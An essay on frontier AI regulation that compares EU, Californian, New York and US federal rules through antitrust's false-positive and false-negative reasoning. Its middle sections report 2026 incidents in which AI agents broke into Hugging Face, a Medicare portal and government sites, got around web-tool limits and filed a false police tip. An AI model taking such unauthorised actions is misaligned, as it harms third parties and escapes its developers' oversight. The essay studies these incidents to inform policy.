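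In November the Commission asked the two companies further questions about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Five months from a break-in to a possible investigation is slow for a technology that changes every few weeks, though quick compared with the Microsoft case, which took the Commission more than five years to decide.

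The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubted this in October. If those experts are right, the Act contains a false negative by design, because the exemption that protects harmless experiments from regulation would also cover an experiment that damages somebody else's computers.

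The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the enforcement team at 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A regulator this small cannot pursue most cases, even when its rules allow it to.

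Some Europeans already think the EU has been too passive. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. In November, three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims.

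It is too early to call the Commission's restraint a mistake, since asking questions is a sensible first step when the facts are unclear. It would also be wrong to infer from the text of the Act that the Commission will intervene readily, because Duso and his colleagues found that its record on mergers did not match its strict reputation.

### More time for other firms

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the EU was relaxing other parts of the Act. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

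The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and national authorities, which would have made compliance too costly to justify keeping the original date. This is an argument about false positives, because without standards a careful firm cannot tell what it has to do and may spend money on the wrong precautions or withdraw a useful product. Meanwhile, people rejected for a job or a loan by a badly designed system go without the protection the Act was meant to give them.

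The Omnibus also softened some smaller duties. Firms that make or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Companies whose systems were already on the market by August 2026 also got four more months to start marking AI-generated content in a form that computers can detect.

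The amendments made the law stricter in other respects. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. When a developer did not intend its system for this purpose, the ban applies only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not put adequate safeguards in place. This limits false positives by sparing developers who took care.

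The AI Office also gained new powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. It can open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, inspect a company's premises in the EU, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It can also close an investigation by making the company's promises binding, as in competition cases.

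The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over frontier models, as Lawfare pointed out when the amendments were still a proposal. In the same summer, the EU therefore became more lenient towards thousands of ordinary firms and began to enforce the law against a handful of frontier developers.

### California's veto and what replaced it

California nearly adopted a law similar to the EU's. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

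The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Earlier drafts allowed penalties for careless practices that had not yet led to harm or an imminent threat, but the legislature removed those penalties after developers objected.

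Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and his veto message addressed both errors. He warned that the bill could curtail innovation by applying strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks. He also thought it might miss smaller, specialised models that were equally dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

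Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that California begin with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They acknowledged that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right. The group could take those fears seriously and still prefer transparency, because disclosure is a small burden if the fears are wrong and gives the state better evidence if they are right.

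Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and reserves most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

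The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish these documents, breaks its own framework, misses a report or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law excuses false statements about such risks if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 therefore makes it hard to penalise a safe developer and easy to overlook an unsafe one. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it fully and release a dangerous model without breaking this law. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. It could still qualify if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

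The penalties probably also deter less than the EU's. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in turnover and can save $10 million by skipping some safety work. The highest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, so even a 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $15 million, more than the saving. One California penalty of $1 million would leave the developer $9 million ahead even if it were certain to pay. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit would damage the company's reputation, but the gap between the EU and California penalties would still be very large.

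There is little public evidence of how well SB 53 works. The state office that receives the incident reports does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

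Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in 2026. The final version drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and takes most of its duties from California's SB 53. Its rule on reporting incidents is stricter than California's, giving developers 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

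| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| **What the authority must show** | From no suspicion (questions) to an intentional or negligent breach (fines) | A violation; for the largest penalties, also harm or an imminent threat | A missing or false disclosure, or a breach of the developer's own framework | Much the same as SB 53 |
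| **Can it stop a release?** | Yes | Yes, through a court | No | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Who decides** | The Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice | A court | A court | A court |

In both states, legislators voted for the power to stop a dangerous release, but the governor insisted on a milder law. American lawmakers were therefore divided about which error to fear, and the final laws don't show how close two large states came to the European approach.

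### Washington against the states

The federal government has mostly tried to reduce regulation. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to override such laws failed in Congress that December.

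Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so in March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national law that would displace many state rules.

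The administration is mainly concerned about false positives. It argues that fifty different sets of rules would burden developers and help China catch up. Compliance costs do rise when state rules differ, but SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are similar enough that a developer can largely prepare for both at once. Overriding the state laws without an adequate federal replacement would also remove the few duties that now help American officials discover unsafe practices.

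Trump's statements on AI were mixed in the autumn of 2026. He called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax" (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). A few weeks later he created a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A task force can advise or coordinate, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release. In early November he said that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

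Uuk reports that Virkkunen disputes that regulation and innovation conflict, arguing that good rules create the trust on which innovation depends. Citing the Financial Times, Uuk also reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The new Congress may be less willing to override the states.

The same administration has been tougher on large technology companies in antitrust than in AI regulation. While it opposed robust regulation of AI, its antitrust enforcers were asking appeals courts for tougher remedies against Google and another chance to pursue Meta.

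### Are Europeans simply more cautious?

A popular explanation for this is that Europeans fear new risks and Americans tolerate them. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, tests that idea by comparing how the US and Europe have regulated risks to health, safety, the environment and security. Earlier writers had usually argued from a few famous disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food. Such disputes are a poor guide to the general pattern, since they became famous because the two sides disagreed.

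The researchers instead compiled a list of nearly 3,000 risks and drew 100 of them at random. For each risk, they judged whether European or American regulation was stricter in each year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average over the whole period, and some evidence that Europe became modestly stricter relative to the US after about 1990. For most risks, relative strictness did not change.

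In the book's case studies, whether Europe or the US was more cautious depended on the risk. Europe was more cautious about genetically modified crops, hormones in beef and climate change. The US was more cautious about fine-particle air pollution, terrorism after 2001, and the spread of mad cow disease through blood donations, and it turned away donors who had spent too long in Britain.

The study ended in 2004, so a larger gap may have opened since. Its simple average also gives minor and major risks the same weight. Still, random sampling makes it much better evidence about national temperament than any list of well-known cases, including one that adds AI and antitrust.

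A more specific explanation is that the US has more to lose if regulators hold back a safe model. Most frontier developers are American, so the US would lose more jobs, investment and military advantage. Europeans would lose the use of the model but much less of the industry. European governments have also been wary of strict rules when their own companies were at stake. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without any penalties. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies training their own large models.

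## Which of antitrust's reasons hold for frontier AI?

National interest may help explain why governments chose their rules, but it does not justify those rules. People who want lenient rules for AI often borrow their justification from antitrust, where the fear of false positives depends on six premises. Easterbrook argued that monopolies correct themselves, that mistaken prohibitions persist and chill other firms, and that courts judge unfamiliar conduct badly. *Trinko* added that an antitrust suit achieves little where another regulator is already at work. The other two premises are that a court that misses the harm at first can still deal with it later, and that customers can do something to protect themselves in the meantime. These usually go unstated because they seem obvious when the harm is a high price.

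### Forbearance and precaution

In comments to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), where Manne works, argues for leniency. It recommends "strategic forbearance", under which agencies would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, watch what goes wrong, and write specific rules once they had evidence. ICLE expects rules written earlier to contain "targeting errors", forbidding useful things and missing the real harms. If so, a strict rule could produce more false positives without reducing false negatives.

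In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues for intervening early. A black swan is an event that has an extreme impact and is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Kolt thinks AI could cause such events and market forces are unlikely to prevent them. He therefore argues that regulators should give extra weight to the worst cases when they compare costs and benefits.

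*Synthetic futures and competition law* defends the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act against a serious threat before the science is settled. Lianos, its author, worries about irreversible damage and about "fat tails", where extreme losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. An authority facing these may reasonably prefer type I errors to type II, as long as its measures are proportionate and it introduces them in steps, learning as it goes. The article is about harm to competition, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to safety. But irreversible damage and fat tails, if anything, describe a biological attack better than they describe a concentrated market.

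Both camps want regulators to learn from experience, but they disagree about what should happen to developers in the meantime. The answer depends on how many of antitrust's premises hold for AI.

### Does competition punish unsafe development?

In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court called monopoly prices an important part of the free-market system, because the chance to charge them attracts talented people and encourages risk-taking. High prices therefore attract competitors, but a competitor can profit from a developer's cuts to safety testing only if customers notice them and prefer a safer model.

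Some customers will avoid a model known for breaking into other people's computer systems. A bank that lets AI agents work inside its own systems has good reason to. Developers also react to each other's public failures. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that its own models had caused a break-in that Hugging Face had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Two days later Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its own tests. It found cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The EU's AI Office did not send its first formal questions until a month later.

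The changes went beyond testing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing some training and releases, but that neither was stopping.

Kolt gives two reasons to expect too little of this. Developers face heavy pressure to outpace competitors, and they do not pay for most of the harm they might cause society. Suppose two developers compete for contracts worth $100 million, and an extra month of safety tests costs each of them $5 million. If both test or neither does, they split the contracts equally. If only one tests, the other reaches customers first and wins $70 million of the contracts. Each untested model also exposes both firms to an expected loss of $10 million, because a scandal would hurt the whole industry.

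| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns $45m, B earns $45m | A earns $15m, B earns $60m |
| **A does not test** | A earns $60m, B earns $15m | A earns $30m, B earns $30m |

Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both tested than if both skipped them. A developer that wants to slow down therefore needs its competitors to slow down too, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint letter about "pacing the frontier". A binding agreement would be more useful than a letter, but agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are suspect under antitrust law.

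New entrants do not help much either. They lower prices because buyers can choose the cheapest seller. Entry does not reduce the risk of an accident in the same way, because people outside the market are exposed to every developer, including the most careless one. A sixth company training frontier models would give customers another option but would also be another possible source of harm to everyone else.

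Self-correction therefore works for defects that customers can see and care about, but is unreliable for others. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but it looked for incidents only after OpenAI's had become public. It then corrected its testing quickly. Regulators can require companies to make incidents public, which is what prompted Anthropic's correction.

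### Can a regulator repair a missed harm later?

The antitrust cases against Google and Meta showed that late remedies are imperfect even for monopoly. Late remedies also require somebody to know about the harm, and the dates of four incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to find out.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations during tests | From April | From 23 July | 30 July |
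| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | To the agency on 10 September, publicly by 24 September |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | By mid-July | By mid-July | By Hugging Face in mid-July, by OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | To the police on 7 October, publicly on 9 October |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare case from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

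OpenAI's security team found the break-in during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

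OpenAI apologised four days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that the company should have responded better. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

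Three days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. It withheld many details, partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

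ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports one case in more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on random web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote to the Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

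All of this damage was small enough to repair. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A developer can also change or withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, much faster than a court can restore competition to a market.

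Delay matters more when a harm grows. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early on, when the evidence is weakest. Waiting improves the evidence, but by then it may be too late to do anything useful with it. The damage from the Medicare break-in stayed about the same over the twelve weeks before the agency heard of it, but a harm that doubled every week would have grown about 4,000-fold in that time.

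Lianos separates harms that cost a modest amount to reverse from harms that no realistic sum could reverse. The four 2026 incidents are in the first group. If somebody steals a model's weights and copies them widely, or uses a model to make a pathogen and releases it, no later order can undo the harm. Antitrust's premise that harm can be reversed later therefore holds for everything publicly known to have gone wrong in the four incidents, but not for the harms that most worry advocates of precaution.

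### What small incidents reveal about large ones

Small incidents can reveal faults that could also cause large ones. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic's view that its July incidents showed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A model that will break into a statistics portal to finish a report might do the same to a hospital or a power company.

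The incidents also tested the people and procedures around the models. They gave direct evidence that developers could take months to notice what their agents had done, and that a government agency might not see a warning when it came. A larger incident would probably be noticed sooner because its effects would be more visible, but this would help less if the first visible effect were the damage itself.

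It is much harder to estimate how often a public model would behave this way. The agents in the Medicare case and in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were running without the normal safeguards, and an outside company had misconfigured one of Anthropic's tests, which let the model reach the internet. The incidents are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use. But the list also contains only the incidents that somebody found. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare break-in, and nobody knows how many other incidents such searches have missed.

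A run of harmless incidents is also weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If one incident in ten did serious damage, there would still be about a 12% chance that none of the first twenty did. This assumes the incidents are independent; twenty incidents with a common cause may provide little more evidence than one. Kolt and his colleagues give reasons to doubt that incidents are independent. Many products depend on the same few models, so one defect can appear in all of them at once. Kolt and his colleagues also cite research in which models that produced insecure code tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings.

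Still, not every small incident is a near-catastrophe. A large disaster usually requires several conditions at once, such as a capable model, access to a critical system and no human who can stop it. Kolt and colleagues themselves expect less severe risks from systems with few connections to others. The incidents show that one of these conditions exists, but not how likely the others are to be present at the same time.

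### Can the people at risk protect themselves?

A monopolist's customers have few good choices, but they know what they are paying. They can buy less, look for substitutes, complain or sue. Competitors are even better placed to respond, since a company like Sun knows which information it was refused and has a strong commercial reason to act.

Businesses that buy AI models can also respond by testing a model before use, restricting what it may do, demanding compensation in the contract, or switching suppliers. For harms to these customers, the premise holds about as well as it does in antitrust, and perhaps better, because several companies offer similar models.

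The Philadelphia police and Services Australia were harmed as third parties. An agent reached them while somebody else was testing or using it, and they did not know until the developer told them. Organisations can secure their websites against intruders, but they cannot negotiate safety terms with a company whose product they never bought. The general public is even less able to negotiate over the diffuse harms to society that Kolt has in mind.

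ICLE's favourite precedent makes the same distinction. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 barred the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety rules for commercial human spaceflight for several years, unless there was a serious incident. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their informed consent. ICLE credits the law with helping to create a thriving industry and with giving the FAA enough flight data to write better rules.

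But the FAA kept its power to license launches, investigate accidents and protect people on the ground. Congress let passengers accept risk only for themselves. For AI, the same approach would support leniency towards a risky product whose users understand the risk, and continued supervision of anything that could hurt people who never agreed to take part. It would also mean a serious incident could end the forbearance early.

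Third parties do have political remedies. The Medicare break-in led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. But political remedies are a slow response to a single incident, and they end in regulation, so they hardly show that regulation is unnecessary.

### Do mistaken prohibitions last?

A bad rule keeps the force of law, unlike a product that nobody likes, which disappears. ICLE quotes Manne and Gus Hurwitz on this point and supports it with examples from older technology. In January 2018, General Motors asked the US road-safety regulator to exempt a self-driving car from standards that assumed a human driver. The agency took 15 months just to ask for public comments, and GM withdrew the request in 2020, before the agency had decided. The standards made sense when the agency wrote them but became a false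 positive when the technology changed, and even the exemption procedure, which was designed for such cases, did not fix the problem in time.

ICLE also cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure covers businesses throughout the economy, so it is weak evidence about the cost of rules for a handful of frontier developers with large legal departments. Compliance costs are a better argument against rules that also apply to small firms, which must spread the same fixed cost over fewer sales.

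AI rules have so far been easier to undo than *Dr. Miles* was. President Trump revoked the Biden order on frontier models after fifteen months, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before they took effect. An order that delays one model would last even less time, because the developer can satisfy it or replace the model. ICLE itself recommends that AI rules expire automatically unless legislators renew them, and that agencies review them regularly. If lawmakers took that advice, mistaken rules would do less harm, so there would be less reason to avoid making them.

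The chilling effect does not depend on how long a rule lasts, and with frontier AI it may take the unusual form of discouraging developers from looking for problems. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about themselves. If every admission led to a large penalty, a developer might search its records less carefully or test its models less aggressively. A regulator could then receive fewer reports even as more incidents occurred. Punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself would reduce this risk, but it would not reach a developer that never looks for incidents.

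The worry in antitrust that mistakes will last is therefore a good reason to be careful with general rules about how developers must build their models, because many firms must follow such rules and legislators may neglect to update them. It is a weaker objection to a temporary order against one model.

### Is the regulator a worse judge than the market?

Judges struggle to tell whether a strange contract is harmful, and officials may find AI harder. Kolt and his colleagues observe that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what new AI systems will be able to do. ICLE adds that rules designed for one kind of product may misfire on another. US approval of medical devices, for example, assumes a fixed design, so software that improves as it processes more cases may need a new review whenever it changes. (The US drug and medical device regulator now lets manufacturers specify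 some of those changes in advance.)

Easterbrook, however, trusted markets more than judges because thousands of buyers can discover whether a practice serves them, even if nobody can explain why. Buyers are much worse at discovering whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon or would behave differently outside a test. A regulator that can examine the model and the developer's records knows more about both than buyers do.

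The developer usually knows the most, but not always enough. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false police tip. When the regulator, the customers and the developer are all poorly informed, the regulator's ignorance is a reason to be cautious about what it orders, but not a reason to assume that the developer is right.

An official can check whether a test environment has an internet connection, whether the developer keeps records of what its agents do, and how quickly the developer tells the victims of a break-in. But nobody can yet tell with confidence whether a new model will ever cause a catastrophe. In *Trinko*, Scalia endorsed Phillip Areeda's view that courts should not impose a duty to deal that they cannot explain or reasonably supervise. Applied to AI, this view would rule out a general order to "make the model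 safe" but allow an order to disconnect a test from the internet.

### Is another regulator already doing the job?

The Supreme Court declined to intervene in *Trinko* partly because two regulators were already overseeing Verizon, and it accepted that antitrust was worth its disadvantages where no regulator was doing that job. It also quoted Areeda and Hovenkamp's treatise, under which a court should reject claims for access to an essential facility where an agency "has effective power to compel sharing", so a regulator that lacked such power in practice would not have been enough.

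For frontier AI, the equivalent would be an authority that can find out about unsafe practices, order a developer to change them, penalise it if it does not, and check afterwards. The EU's AI Office has these powers in law, but it has barely begun to use them and has few staff. The US federal government has no close equivalent. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed what President Trump called a "constitution" at the White House, promising to police themselves. ABC News reports that Trump described it as "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives no agency the power to impose a penalty.

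In October, Anthropic's disclosures about government websites prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Such a directive may improve security, but it reacts to one event and is a poor substitute for the weekly and daily reports that Verizon had to file. California can penalise a developer that fails to report or breaks its own safety framework, but it cannot stop a dangerous release.

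*Trinko*, the most famous US decision on false positives, therefore gives less support to forbearance in AI than its reputation suggests. A central reason for the Court's restraint was that effective regulators were already in place. In the earlier example based on Verizon, they raised the break-even probability from about 17% to 67%. Where there are no such regulators, that reason disappears and the lower figure applies. This does not prove that any particular AI rule is worthwhile, since the Court was deciding whether to expand one area of antitrust law.

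Supporters of forbearance reply that ordinary law already covers the harms AI might cause. Abbott (2024), in *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that US criminal and civil law applies to AI as it does to any other technology, and mentions an investigation into landlords' alleged use of AI software to fix rents. ICLE likewise relies on agencies that enforce laws against deception, discrimination and unsafe products. These laws work best when a company uses AI to do something already illegal, and less well when an AI agent does something its developer never intended.

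A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in will test how far existing law applies to AI agents. On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a state computer-crime law against accessing systems "knowingly and without permission". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

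A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff. This rules out the obvious defence but doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's, so the court may also have to decide whether LASST can use the provision at all. The group wants a court order to prevent a repeat (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*), so even this attempt to use liability law would have a judge do some of a regulator's work.

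Liability has advantages over regulation. Nobody has to define safe practice in advance, and developers can use what they know about their own models to decide which precautions are worth their cost. A firm that harms no one has little to fear. Liability also has a precedent in space launch, where operators remained liable for damage. For moderate, visible harms with an identifiable cause, it may be a better substitute for regulation than critics of forbearance acknowledge.

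Liability deters less when victims cannot trace the harm, as Services Australia could not until OpenAI wrote to it, or when the harm is spread so thinly that nobody finds it worthwhile to sue. It also deters less when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay a tenth of it at most, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how developers design and train their models while leaving general laws in place. Liability would then have to deal with most of the risk, including the kinds of harm it deters least.

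### Market power is not danger

European competition law does not offer a ready-made alternative. It places a special responsibility on dominant firms because of their market power, but the danger of an AI model depends on what it can do, who can use it and how well the developer controls it. The market leader could have the safest model available while a company with 2% of the market trains one that helps people make biological weapons.

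Applied literally, the European approach would produce both errors, burdening a careful market leader and overlooking a careless newcomer. It might not apply to any developer, since the Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share and several frontier developers compete for the same customers. The AI Act avoids the problem by using as its main test the computing power used in training, which is a rough measure of what a model can do and does not depend on market share. California's revenue threshold is closer to the competition approach, so it exempts a small developer from most duties even if its model is as dangerous as a large developer's.

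One of the European courts' reasons also applies to frontier AI. In the Microsoft case, they favoured early action because network effects would make lost competition hard to restore. Irreversible harm is a reason to act early whether or not a dominant firm causes it. Lianos extends this reasoning to AI markets, but the harm feared there is still a loss of competition.

More competition can make the safety problem worse. Judge Mehta ordered Google to share search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, to help them catch up. That is good for customers, but it may also add to the pressure on developers to shorten their tests. A competition authority that fears false negatives will want more companies developing AI, while a safety regulator with the same fear may want development to slow down.

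## How likely must harm be before intervention is worth its cost?

Antitrust's reasons for caution apply to only some AI harms, so an AI regulator cannot simply copy its threshold for intervention from US or EU competition law. The regulator can calculate a threshold, but only for a particular measure.

### A threshold for each measure

Suppose a measure costs society K whether or not the developer's practices are dangerous. If they are dangerous, doing nothing leads to a loss L, and the measure prevents a share e of that loss.

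The basic formula divides the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of both errors. A false positive wastes K. A false negative costs eL − K, because society suffers harm that the measure would have prevented but saves the price of the measure. The two costs add up to eL, so the break-even probability is

p* = K / (eL).

If K is larger than eL, the measure wastes money even when harm is certain.

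*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) starts from a special case of this rule. In its model, adopting AI brings a benefit b and may do damage d, which is larger than b. If nobody can learn anything more, society should adopt AI only when the probability of damage is below b/d. Blocking adoption always gives up b and prevents all of d, so K is b, L is d and e is 1.

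Two invented examples show how far apart the thresholds for different measures can be. In both, the possible loss is $1 trillion.

The first measure is a duty to publish safety tests and report incidents. It costs $50 million, enough for ten developers to hire 20 extra employees each at $250,000 per employee. If it prevents 5% of the loss, eL is $50 billion and the threshold is 0.1%.

The second is a ten-week pause in developing new models. People can still use the existing models, so society loses only the improvement that new ones would have brought. If that improvement is worth $100 billion a year, the pause costs roughly $20 billion. If the pause prevents 20% of the loss, eL is $200 billion and the threshold is 10%.

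A regulator that puts the chance of harm at 1% should therefore require disclosure and reject the pause. It can make both decisions without a general view on which type of error is worse.

| Assumptions | Threshold for disclosure | Threshold for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1% | 10% |
| The measure costs twice as much | 0.2% | 20% |
| The measure prevents a tenth as much | 1% | 100% |
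| The loss is $100 billion | 1% | 100% |
| The loss is $10 trillion | 0.01% | 1% |

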